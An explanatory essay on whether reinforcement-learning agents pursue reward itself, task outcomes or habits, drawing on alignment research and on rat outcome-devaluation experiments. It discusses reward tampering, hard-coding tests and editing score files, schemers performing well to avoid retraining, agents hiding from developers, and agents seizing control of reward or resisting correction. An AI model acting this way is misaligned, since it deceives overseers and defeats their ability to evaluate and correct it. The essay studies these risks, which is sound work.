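# Testing whether trained agents pursue reward itself or learned habits

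## Reward, outcomes and habits in trained agents

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a conversation. A training process gives its behaviour a numerical score, called the reward signal, and a learning algorithm uses that score to adjust the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models this way.

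A high score shows that the training worked, but not what the agent learned. The agent may have learned fixed responses to familiar situations. It may instead choose its actions to bring about an outcome of the task, such as collecting a coin or producing a working program. Or it may choose them to get the reward signal itself, which would give it a reason to interfere with whatever computes that signal.

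Psychologists faced a similar problem with laboratory rats trained to press a lever for food. They developed two tests of whether a rat presses because it expects and wants the food, or out of habit. In outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes the food worthless to the rat and checks whether it presses less. In contingency degradation, the experimenter makes food as likely without a press as with one, and again checks whether the rat presses less. Both tests can be used on artificial agents with some changes.

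### How reward changes a policy

At each step the agent receives an observation, and its policy, a rule that is usually a neural network, uses it to pick an action. The environment changes in response and supplies the next observation. One run from start to finish is called an episode. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from the present step onward, usually with later rewards counting for less. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99. A reward of 1 then counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so quicker solutions have a slightly higher return.

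Two lines, simplified from the same survey, show where the reward enters:

action = π(state; θ)

new θ = A(old θ, state, action, reward)

Here π is the policy, and the state is the information the agent acts on, in simple cases just the latest observation. The weights θ are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and A is the learning algorithm. The reward appears only in the second line. The policy turns states into actions, while the algorithm uses rewards to change the weights on a slower time scale.

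Policy-gradient methods, a widely used family of reinforcement learning algorithms, use reward to adjust an agent's weights. Suppose an agent earns an average return of 4 from some state, and in one episode it earns 6. The algorithm shifts the weights in the direction that makes that episode's actions more probable, by an amount proportional to the difference, +2. If an episode earns 3, the update makes its actions less probable. The update rule does not give the return to the policy as an input. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) derives the rule in full.

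The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* argues that training is closer to selective breeding than to giving a dog biscuits for sitting. A breeder tells a hundred dogs to sit and breeds only from those that do. Eventually the dogs sit on command, though none ever got a biscuit. The analogy is slightly off, since a breeder must wait for good variants to turn up, whereas the algorithm adjusts a single network action by action. An agent can represent something that never reaches it as a reward input. It might see a score on a display, and a language model can read about how developers train language models. The essay is therefore too quick to conclude that a model obviously cannot learn to pursue "get more reward" because it never sees the reward.

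Once training stops, the agent is frozen, meaning its weights no longer change. A frozen agent can run for years without anyone computing a reward, so saying that it acts "to get reward" may be literally false.

Some designers include the reward in the agent's observations. Jensen describes a network that repeatedly chooses between two options, each with an unknown chance of giving a reward. Its inputs include its previous action and reward, and it can learn which option is better within an episode even though its weights are fixed. But an agent that observes its reward need not act on it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When it was then paired with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following and repeatedly lost reward, even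 though its observations included those losses.

### Three kinds of agent

A model-free agent learns which actions to take directly from past reward, without a model of what those actions lead to. Jensen sums up the result as a stored rule, "when in state s, take action a". Policy-gradient agents hold such a rule in their network. Q-learning, another model-free method, stores one number for each pair of state and action, an estimate of the return, and picks the action with the highest number. After each step it corrects the estimate:

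Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In this rule, r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount per step (0.99 in the example above), and η sets the size of the correction. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and the agent's estimate. The stored number doesn't show which rewards produced it, so a 5 from berries looks the same as a 5 from coins. Agents that learn this way decide quickly but need a lot of experience.

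A model-based agent has a learned or given model that predicts the outcomes of its actions and the rewards they bring. It simulates sequences of actions in the model, adds up the predicted rewards, and takes the first action of the best sequence. A frozen model-based agent therefore still chooses actions by predicted reward, even though it receives none from outside. Planning far ahead takes a lot of computation because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so many programs search a few steps ahead and then fall back on stored model-free values. Psychologists have proposed that humans use the same mixture, which they call "plan-until-habit".

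A sequence-model agent picks actions by predicting the next item in a sequence of observations, actions and sometimes rewards. The best-known design, from *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on sequences of states, actions and returns-to-go (the total reward still to come in the episode). An operator enters a desired return, and the network continues the sequence with actions that fit it. A sequence model may struggle to combine the good half of one recorded episode with the good half of another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the central limitation of the approach. Language models are sequence models too, usually without any entry for reward. Developers often train language-model agents further with policy gradients, a model-free method.

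### The berry picker and its counter

In a simple example, an agent moves around a field of five by five cells that contains one berry. The agent can step in four directions or pick. If it picks while standing on the berry's cell, the berry drops into its basket and a new one appears in a random cell. A counter stands behind a gate beside the field, and the agent can see its display. A sensor in the basket raises the counter by one for each berry. After every step, the training program reads the counter and uses any rise as the reward signal. Pressing a button on the counter also raises it. The gate stays shut during training.

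A similar example, the rocks-and-diamonds world, appeared earlier in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019). The designers want an agent to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Two floor tiles hold the reward program's values for a rock and a diamond, and stepping on a tile flips its value between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives will set both values to +1 and then push both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

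After enough training the berry picker crosses the field by the shortest route and picks without fail. Three descriptions fit what it does.

The agent may repeat a habit, a response that a situation triggers regardless of what the response now leads to. The agent can stand in 25 places and the berry can lie in 25, which makes 625 arrangements. A list with one suitable action for each arrangement is enough for flawless picking, and the list doesn't need to include the information that berries are worth having.

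An agent rewarded for getting berries may be outcome-seeking, meaning it chooses its actions because they lead to berries and would go on doing so if berries no longer earned reward.

Or it may want the counter to rise. This is reward-seeking. The agent represents the reward signal, or whatever assigns it, and chooses actions by what it believes will be rewarded. Berries matter to it only because, with the gate shut, picking them is the one way to move the counter. (Even this description is loose. Reward-seekers could care about a sensor reading, a judge's verdict or a number in a database, and according to *Scheming AIs* (2023) they might then behave very differently in new situations.)

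Here, "want" refers to what the agent's choices depend on and implies nothing about feelings. The training record does not settle what those choices depend on. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal when an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well, and they stress that the agent need not represent the goal internally. In that weak sense, the berry picker's behaviour is consistent with both getting berries and raising the counter. The list of 625 responses would also produce this behaviour.

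### Why the score cannot decide

With the gate shut, the number of berries picked equals the rise of the counter in every episode. The same policy is therefore best for both, and the list of responses can produce the same moves. The training program scores behaviour, so equal behaviour earns equal reward. If the agent improves from eight berries an episode to ten, it could have a better list of responses, or it could have become better at getting berries or at raising the counter. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, make the same point about an idealised agent that has to infer its goal from the rewards it observes. The agent may conclude that its designers wanted the reward itself to be sent, and no observation can refute that.

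Suppose the counter were faulty and also rose whenever the agent bumped into the fence. An agent that wanted only berries would ignore the fence and score lower than one that wanted the counter to rise, so a very high score would be evidence against the view that the agent wants only berries. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues more generally that when the reward signal is flawed, training favours motivations other than the ones the developers intended. However, an agent that simply had a habit of bumping into the fence would score just as well as one that wanted the counter to rise.

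For this reason, reward hacking (earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend) is by itself weak evidence of reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a coding model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. The model could be following a narrow learned rule without ever reasoning about how its work is scored.

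An agent's skill is also poor evidence of its goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles expertly, but it ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. Its skill therefore did not show whether it had been pursuing the coin in training.

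### When the gate opens

Once the agent can reach the counter, the three descriptions predict different behaviour. Only wanting the counter to rise would by itself give the agent a reason to leave the berries and press the button. Pressing it would be reward tampering, which means changing the process that computes or records reward instead of doing the task. It is disputed whether training tends to produce agents of this kind, but the answer matters for predicting what agents will do in new situations. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on behavioural selection, argues that a competent reward-seeker will look for new ways to get reward as they become available, whereas an agent with a patchwork of drives tuned to its training is unlikely to pursue strategies that training never contained.

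For a language model that writes software, the intended outcome is a working program, and the reward is the verdict of a grader, which may be a test suite, another model or a person. Højmark and colleagues point out that a well-behaved model and a reward-seeking one can behave identically while a grader is evaluating them. Penalising bad behaviour may then teach the reward-seeking model only what that grader penalises. A good result on a safety evaluation is also much weaker evidence of safety, because a model that seeks the grader's approval would produce one anyway.

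Habit, outcome-seeking and reward-seeking are simplified categories, and a real agent may well mix them, just as animals use both model-free and model-based control. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* allows for "kludges", combinations of motivations and rote patterns that together earn high reward though none would do so alone. Some of these may operate only in certain contexts. The essay cites a model, studied by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, that aimed to reward hack in coding tasks but behaved well in ordinary chat. Similarly, the berry picker might cross the field out of habit and weigh its options only when it passes the open gate. An experimenter who tested it only in the middle of the field would then find the habit and miss the decision-making at the gate.

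## What it means to pursue reward itself

AI safety researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) gave a behavioural criterion for pursuing reward in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it earns a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting the reward over completing the task when it could not do both. The berry picker would face this choice if it could either press the button on the counter or pick berries with the basket's sensor disconnected.

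The criterion covers only what the agent chooses. A berry picker that had learned to press every button it saw could meet the criterion without representing the counter as a source of reward. Reward-seeking is narrower, since the agent must press the button because of what it believes about reward.

TurnTrout argues in an essay that reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce agents that value reward above everything else. A 2023 note limits this argument to model-free policy-gradient training. The argument has several premises, and there is a serious objection to each.

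### Reward strengthens what led to it

The update rule makes rewarded actions more probable, which TurnTrout describes as strengthening the computations behind those actions. For example, someone who enjoys a slice of pizza may have been thinking that the shop was nearby and that it would be fun to see friends. The reward makes those thoughts more likely to recur, but it does not create thoughts about reward. If the diner had instead been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", the reward would have strengthened that thought, and enough such meals could produce a person who cares about reward itself.

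The objection is that the update rule puts no limit on what the trained network can compute. Imagine two networks that learn, by the same policy-gradient method, to choose between a left and a right lever. One has no inputs, and the left lever always pays during its training. If its designers freeze it and move the payoff to the right lever, it goes on choosing left forever. The other, like the network Jensen describes, has its past choices and rewards among its inputs, and the payoff switches sides many times during its training. After freezing, it may lose five times in a row and then move to the right lever and stay there. The training method had no model of levers or payoffs, yet it built a network that finds the reward and follows it. (Some networks even learn to plan under model-free training.)

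So a model-free method can produce a network that maximises reward, but this doesn't show that the lever network values reward. The rule "switch after five losses" would produce the same choices, and nothing in the network's training shows whether the network would tamper with the record if it could.

### Where thoughts about reward come from

TurnTrout's next premise is that an agent in early training has no thoughts about reward for the training to strengthen. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those computations. Later the robot works out that the button triggers the updates. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to press it again, but its training so far has given it no reason to want that.

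The robot might press the button by accident and learn to keep pressing it. Theorems guarantee that some reinforcement learning algorithms will find the policy with the highest reward, whatever the source of that reward, but the theorems assume very thorough exploration. TurnTrout replies that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself, so practical agents leave many actions untried, possibly including tampering.

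However, training can build computations that were not there at the start. A language model begins as random numbers and ends up using the meanings of words. An agent might come to represent reward in the same way. A defender of the premise can answer that text prediction supplies the correct next word every time, so the updates directly favor whatever improves the prediction. A maze-running agent has to tell exits from walls, so training builds features for exits and walls. The agent has no comparable need to represent the number in a computer's memory that triggers its updates. This answer is convincing for simple game-playing agents, but weaker where the best action depends on how the reward is computed.

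Language models are trained on text about reward and reward-seeking machines before reinforcement learning begins, so the premise is false for them. In a second essay, from 2025, TurnTrout admits he missed this and considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. Reinforcement can strengthen thoughts about reward that a model already has. A model may also have learned the stereotype that a clever AI pursues reward, and may act it out once it comes to see itself as a clever AI.

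### What a high score selects for

Training selects agents for high reward, which is a common argument for expecting them to seek it. TurnTrout points out that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet most human desires are for other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always comes with it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward.

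This holds only while reward and task match perfectly, which is rare outside toy examples. Test suites miss bugs, and human graders sometimes prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. Each such flaw, like the berry picker's faulty counter, favours a system that understands the scoring and acts on it over one that only tries to do the task. This is true even if the agent has never found a reward button.

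A fixed habit can exploit a single flaw in a grader as well as a policy of pursuing reward can. When there are thousands of different flaws, one general policy of working out what the grader will reward can exploit them all, including new ones. TurnTrout allows for something like this in an agent that has to solve mazes and write sonnets, since both tasks can strengthen reasoning about reward, while each strengthens its own task-specific skills only part of the time. The selection argument is therefore weak for a berry picker with an accurate counter but strong for a language model trained on many tasks with imperfect graders.

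### Protecting other aims

TurnTrout also expects a capable agent to avoid becoming a reward optimiser. A robot that wants rubbish put away and understands its own training can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead. Less rubbish would then reach the bin, so the robot leaves the button alone. TurnTrout thinks people usually avoid stimulating their own reward systems for the same reason.

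Suppose an agent has been trained on raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and then comes to a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it never enters the maze, training never pushes it towards blueberries. But an agent that can predict how the blueberry would change it can presumably also predict the reward of 100, so it will enter if it ranks plans by predicted reward. Human restraint is weak evidence about how a system trained only on reward would behave, because people also have inborn drives and fears.

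### Planners with desires of their own

Planning agents look like the clearest exception to TurnTrout's view, since they choose whatever their model predicts will bring the most reward. TurnTrout accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to plan perfectly for reward, would pursue reward. But Steve Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that a practical planner is generally not trying to maximise its reward signal.

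The planner Byrnes describes cannot look up the reward for an imagined future. It learns from experience which things in its model of the world tend to bring reward, and plans using these learned values, which Byrnes calls desires. Byrnes compares the learning process to a simple-minded demon that edits the desires. If the agent gives some event 10 points of desire and the event brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the value of whatever the agent was thinking about. Together, the demon and the planner maximise reward, but the planner itself pursues berries, warmth or whatever else the demon has marked as valuable.

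The planner could come to desire the reward signal if it was thinking about the signal when an unexpected reward arrived. Byrnes gives reasons why this may not happen. The updates may give credit mainly to events just before the reward, and they occur only when the reward is surprising. A child learns early that sweets bring reward, and may learn much later that certain brain signals accompany it. By then sweets already predict the reward, so it is no longer a surprise and the brain signals gain no value. Psychologists call this blocking. In the same way, a planning berry picker that valued berries first might learn exactly how the counter works and still not care about it.

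Byrnes distinguishes between a weak drive for reward, where an agent wants more reward if other things are equal, and a strong drive, where it wants nothing else. He thinks the weak drive is more likely. A planner with a weak drive might press the button only when that means giving up just a few berries, so a single test with a tempting button could overestimate or underestimate its drive.

### Why a capable learner might intervene

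Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent will try to take control of how its reward is provided. If their goal-inferring agent were the berry picker, it would hold two hypotheses, that reward depends on the berries it picks and that reward depends on the number on the counter. Once the gate opens, it can test them by pressing the button. The reward rises, which rules out the berry hypothesis and gives the agent a reason to keep the counter rising and to stop anyone from interfering.

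The argument depends on six assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as a person at thinking up explanations of its surroundings, and it must know when an experiment is worth running. It must not start out strongly biased against the counter hypothesis, and it must be able to test that hypothesis without giving up much. Its available actions must include some way to seize control of the reward. It must also be able to outwit the people who would stop it.

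Some of these assumptions fail in some settings. For an agent that has seen only chess positions, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler theory than one about a computer on Earth that simulates chess. An agent that works in the physical world already needs a model of computers and people, so the theory that reward comes from a machine adds little complexity. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead has less reason to experiment, because each experiment uses up much of the time it plans for. Cohen and colleagues discuss such short-sightedness as one possible remedy.

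Cohen and colleagues and TurnTrout disagree about what reward is to the agent. In Cohen and colleagues' formal argument, reward is evidence about a goal that the agent is built to find and pursue. For TurnTrout, reward has already shaped what the agent pursues, and learning where reward comes from need not change that. A monk, for example, may conclude that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it. Cohen and colleagues' view better fits an agent that gets fifty attempts at each of a long series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it must work out what raises the score and then do that. Such an agent investigates the source of its reward, at least inside the games, and it might do the same elsewhere.

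### Future readings and the present reward function

An agent can also choose by reward without having any reason to tamper with the program that computes it. Everitt and colleagues separate two objectives for a planner at step k:

future readings: R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

present function: R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

S is the state of the world and Θ is the settings of the reward program, such as the values on the two floor tiles in the rocks-and-diamonds world. The program scores each future state with the settings it will have by then in the upper line, and with its current settings in the lower line.

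Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the reward function currently gives +1 for a diamond in the goal area and −1 for a rock. The agent could flip the rock tile to +1 and push all three objects into the goal area. Under the changed function, it would get 1 + 2 = 3 per step, more than the 1 it would get for the diamond alone. Under the current function, the same result scores 1 − 2 = −1, so an agent that judges outcomes by the current function has no reason to flip the tile.

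An agent that judges outcomes by its present reward function may still have a reason to protect that function's values. In one version of Everitt and colleagues' example world, the function starts with the wrong values and rewards rocks, but visiting a tile that represents the user corrects them. They show that an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks if it judges by the present function and foresees that its later choices will follow the new values. If it plans as though its later choices would follow the present values, it neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles that set the values, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

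So an agent can interfere with its reward process without caring about reward. The researcher Quintin Pope, quoted in TurnTrout's 2022 essay, similarly argues that the robot might seize its button to stop people from changing what it values.

Judging outcomes by the present reward function doesn't stop an agent from tampering with the function's inputs. If the berry picker dropped pebbles past the sensor in its basket, a function that counts sensor signals would score pebbles as highly as berries, both now and later. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of tampering that needs its own remedies. Their analysis concerns agents that actually pursue the objective in the formula. TurnTrout asks whether training produces such agents.

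### Hard-coding an answer and editing a score

The term "reward hacking" covers two things, according to TurnTrout. One is specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to produce a high-scoring output. The other is reward optimisation, in which it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. By 2025 language models often cheated on programming tasks. Many readers took this as proof that the models wanted reward, but TurnTrout argues that nearly all the observed cases are specification gaming.

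Suppose a model has to write a function that squares any number, but the test checks only that an input of 3 gives 9. The model writes a function that always returns 9. It may have a habit of writing code that handles only the tested input. It may want the test to pass and be indifferent to any reward that follows. Or it may want the reward and see passing the test as the way to get it. The hard-coded answer is equally good evidence for all three, so TurnTrout is right that it does not show that the model's goal is reward.

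Now suppose the model leaves the function broken, opens the file that holds its score and changes 0 to 100. Wanting the test to pass no longer explains what it did, because the test still fails. But the instructions may have told it to get the score to 100, and it could be following them too literally. It may also have learned to edit any file that keeps it from finishing a task. And if the file is only a log that the training process never reads, a model that knew this and wanted the reward used in training would gain nothing by editing it. The edited score is stronger evidence of reward-seeking than the hard-coded answer, but the strength of that evidence also depends on what the model believed the score was for.

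A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it pursues reward itself. TurnTrout lists four readings of a sentence such as "To get higher reward, I should do X". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AIs talk in its training texts. It may also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

TurnTrout still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a reward optimiser. The prediction fails if a trained system chooses reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, and it must not have been instructed to maximise reward or trained on examples of doing so. Requiring it to influence the reward signal is stricter than TurnTrout's own definition. A model that learned its grader's preferences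 and catered to them solely to get reward would be optimising reward, but it would not count against the prediction because it did not interfere with the grader.

Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead thinks current models increasingly act like a system that wants to perform well in training and evaluation, though still somewhat incoherently. Mallen's examples are hard-coding tests, training on test data and playing down problems. A growing variety of tricks would support this reading, because the more tricks models use, the less plausible it is that each comes from a separate habit.

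### Reward as an end and as a means

An agent may value reward for its own sake, or pursue it because it helps with something else. AI safety researchers call an agent a schemer if it performs well in training to gain influence that it can later use for its own goal. It seeks reward so that training won't change that goal and developers will deploy it. A more innocent agent might want to help its users and believe that high reward shows what they want. Højmark and colleagues define the pursuit of reward by whether a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what is rewarded, which can cover all of these cases.

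These agents behave alike only as long as reward serves the further purpose. If developers offer a model the maximum reward for an act that will certainly get it retrained, a model that values reward itself should accept and a schemer should refuse. The helpful model should refuse once it learns that its users do not want the act. Developers can make such an offer openly, in what Redwood Research calls an honest test, but the test works only if the model believes them.

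In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen gives a reason to expect agents to pursue reward as an end more often than as a means. A schemer, which pursues reward as a means, has to reason about whether earning reward serves its long-term goal. During training the answer is always yes, so this extra reasoning never changes what the agent does. It may therefore disappear, leaving an agent that simply wants the reward. This assumes that unused reasoning has some disadvantage or tends to decay, which is plausible but not established.

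### Reward on the episode, return on the action, influence on deployment

Mallen argues that several other goals would lead to the same behaviour in training as wanting reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* arranges them along a causal chain. An action leads to reward, reward leads the algorithm to strengthen the action, and the strengthened behaviour influences what the deployed model does. An agent could value any link in this chain. Mallen uses the term "fitness-seekers" for agents that value influence on deployment or something just before it in the chain.

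The familiar kind of reward-seeker wants a high reward on the current episode. Mallen defines an episode as all the actions that share one reward, so it may be shorter or longer than a conversation. If a model writes a program and then receives a separate reward for reporting its own mistakes, the report belongs to a different episode. A reward-seeker could therefore cheat when writing the program and admit it in the report.

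An agent might instead want the highest return on the single action it is taking. Language-model training often gives one reward at the end, so every action has the same return and this agent behaves just like the reward-seeker. The two behave differently if developers also score individual actions. Suppose an action earns 0.5 but lowers the final reward from 1 to 0.7. Its return is 1.2, compared with 1 for leaving it out. The agent that wants the highest return on the action takes it, while an agent that wants only the final reward does not. Redwood Research suggests that the action-focused agent may be safer, because it is nearly impossible to seize power in one action and the agent has less reason to coordinate its separate actions.

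An agent that wants influence on deployment will give up reward if that helps it be the deployed model. Suppose it finds a bug that would let it overwrite the number used in training. A reward-seeker would exploit the bug even if the tests fail and the logged score stays low, while an influence-seeker would leave it alone because discovery could get it replaced. Mallen concludes that developers would probably notice reward-seekers first, and that training against whatever they notice could produce influence-seekers, which have good reason to stay hidden. A single reward-seeker is in many ways less alarming than a schemer. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a follow-up from May 2026, points out that separate copies of a fitness-seeking model generally do not share a goal.

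Mallen does not count fixed tricks, such as hard-coding the answer to a faulty test, as fitness-seeking, and expects real systems to combine fitness-seeking with other motives. It is unclear what a reward-seeker does once its weights are frozen and nobody computes a reward. It may fall back on its other motives, or it may act as though it were still in training, however strong the evidence against that, because an agent that stopped pursuing reward whenever it believed training was over would sometimes be wrong and lose reward. An agent that always acted as though it were in training would keep choosing actions by their expected reward, even in a test that delivered none.

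## Outcome devaluation in animals and people

A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or the sight of the lever may trigger the press out of habit, regardless of what follows. Most early learning theorists favoured the habit account. They thought that food strengthens the link between a situation and a response, and that the animal need not know that the response produces food. Others, such as the psychologist Edward Tolman, thought that animals learn to expect certain results from their actions. Both accounts predict that a rewarded rat will press, so observing this could not settle the dispute. Around 1980 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed a test that could distinguish between the two accounts.

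### How the test works

The experimenter first trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets, then makes the pellets unattractive while the rat has no access to the lever. One way is to let the rat eat some pellets and then inject it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. After a few such pairings, the rat eats far fewer pellets. The rat must not be able to press the lever during this stage because feeling sick after pressing could weaken the habit itself, and it would then look as though the rat had decided not to work for bad food.

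The other way to devalue the pellets is to let the rat eat its fill of them just before the test. A full rat may press the lever less for any food, so a careful experimenter compares it with rats that have filled up on a different food.

Finally, the rat returns to the lever, and the experimenter counts its presses without delivering any food. This is called an extinction test. If the lever still produced pellets, a rat pressing out of habit would taste the pellets, which now disgust it, and press less after a few. A rat pressing for the food would also press less, so the session's total might not distinguish the two. Without pellets, the rat cannot learn during the test that pressing now leads to something nasty. Devaluation can then lower its pressing only if the rat combines two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad.

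All the rats press less as an extinction test goes on because pressing no longer produces food, so experimenters compare rats whose food has been devalued with a control group whose food has kept its value. The difference between the groups is often largest early in the test and shrinks as all the rats stop pressing. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that the number of minutes analysed can therefore affect whether a study finds a habit.

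Experimenters usually follow the extinction test with a second test in which the lever does produce pellets, to check that the rats have become averse to them. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) describes in detail a 1980 study by Adams that shows why both tests are needed. In extinction, the rats' aversion to the pellets had no detectable effect, and they pressed as much as the controls. They pressed less when the lever produced pellets again, which showed that the aversion was real. An experimenter who had run only the rewarded test could have wrongly concluded that the rats had been pressing for food.

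### The food that came for free

Adams and Dickinson got the opposite result in 1981. Their rats earned 100 pellets, the first 50 for one press each and the rest for about nine presses each. The rats also received a second kind of food whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the earned food, and others ill after they ate the free food. In extinction, rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the other rats.

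The free food rules out some simpler explanations. Both groups had eaten both foods in the same chamber and both had been ill, so general sickness, or a dislike of a place where they got unpleasant food, should have affected them equally. The groups differed in whether the food they now disliked was the one the lever had produced.

The rats still pressed somewhat after the food was devalued. The lecture slides *minor action puzzle* quote Dickinson's later recollection that this remaining pressing seemed unaffected by the food's value, and that "we speculated that this responding was habitual". Part of the behaviour may therefore have been habit, even in the experiment that made the case for goal-directed rats.

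A drop in pressing shows that the rat was pressing for the pellets. It doesn't show whether the rat wants the pellets themselves or a pleasant brain signal they trigger, since nausea makes both less appealing.

### Brief and extended training

In 1982 Adams tested whether long training turns lever pressing into a habit. Some rats earned 100 pellets and others 500, always with one pellet per press. To create an aversion to the pellets, Adams gave half of each group free pellets followed by lithium chloride. The other half got no pellets and a harmless salt injection. In an extinction test, where pressing produced no pellets, the 100-pellet rats with an aversion pressed significantly less than their controls. The 500-pellet rats with an aversion pressed about as much as theirs. Once the lever produced pellets again, all the rats with an aversion pressed less, so the 500-pellet rats had acquired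 the aversion too.

Psychologists call this the overtraining effect, and the usual explanation is that repetition builds habits. Adams's other experiments, as Nelson recounts them, don't fit this explanation very well. When every press earns a pellet, rats that press more also eat more, so Adams trained other rats to earn 50 pellets at one press each and another 50 at about nine presses each, or roughly 500 presses for 100 pellets. Rats that did this within two days still pressed less after devaluation, but those that took ten days did not. Both groups had made about the same number of presses, so something about the spacing mattered.

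In another experiment, some rats pressed a lever only about 550 times and got most of their pellets free, while the lever was withdrawn. Devaluation did not affect their pressing, or that of rats that had pressed thousands of times for a similar amount of food. Rats that had pressed about 550 times but received only 100 pellets did press less after devaluation. Long experience of the food seems to matter here, perhaps more than practice at the lever.

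How the lever pays matters too. On a ratio schedule, the lever pays after a certain number of presses, so pressing twice as fast earns about twice as much. On an interval schedule, it pays for the first press after a certain time has passed, and pressing faster earns little extra. In 1983 Dickinson and two colleagues gave rats some initial training and then just two sessions of 30 pellets each on one schedule or the other. After devaluation, the ratio rats pressed less and the interval rats did not. This held even when the experimenters matched the groups for the chance that a press would pay, or for the time between pellets. (The rats that failed the test in 1980 had also trained mostly on an interval schedule.)

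In a contrary result from 1985, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats to make two different responses for the same food, one moderately and one extensively, and a third response for another food. When they devalued the shared food, the rats reduced both responses for it by similar amounts. One of their later studies suggested that longer training makes rats more sensitive to devaluation. Dickinson proposes that a rat with several things to do keeps experiencing that more responding brings more food, whereas a rat with a single lever settles into a steady rate and stops noticing this relationship. The overtraining effect in rats is therefore real but depends on the set-up, and the classic demonstrations used one response and one food.

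### What the rat has to know

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) sets out two beliefs as conditions for the test. A change in the food's value can affect pressing only if the rat knows that pressing produces this food and decides whether to press based on its judgement of what the food is worth to it now.

An animal that lacks either belief will fail the test, whether or not it has a habit. For example, a rat that never learned which lever produces which food has no reason to avoid one of them. Something similar may happen in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who often keep responding for outcomes that have become worthless. De Wit and colleagues cite a study in which the patients' failures were related to how well they knew which response led to which outcome, but not to how well they knew which response went with which cue. On that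 evidence, the patients failed because they had a poor grasp of what their responses led to, although many researchers had taken such failures as a sign of unusually strong habits.

An animal can also have both beliefs and still fail the devaluation test. In 2003 Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross trained rats to press a lever until devaluing the food no longer affected their pressing, then temporarily switched off a small part of the frontal cortex. The rats again pressed less for a food they had just eaten their fill of. They must have kept their knowledge of what the lever produced throughout the long training, while something stopped that knowledge from controlling their pressing. This is some of the best evidence that animals have a separate habit process, because switching off a brain region restored the rats' sensitivity to devaluation, which they could not have relearned through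 more training in the meantime.

### Tasting the food again

A rat that falls ill after drinking sugar water may not learn that the drink is now worth less to it until it tastes it again. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson tested this in 1991. They trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sugar water in a single session, then injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill, either immediately or after a delay long enough that the rats would not connect the illness with the drink. In extinction, the rats injected immediately pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again since the illness.

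Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning. On their account, the illness creates a hidden link between the drink and nausea. The rat must drink some and feel disgust to learn that the drink has become unpleasant, and the new value affects its pressing only after that.

In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then fed them well before the test. The rats pressed as much as before unless they had previously eaten the pellets while well fed. After long training, even that experience made no difference at first. This resembled the overtraining effect, but it was caused by the many pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, not the many times they had pressed. Overtrained rats did press less after eating more pellets while well fed, so their persistence came at least partly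 from an outdated estimate of how good the pellets were rather than from a fixed habit.

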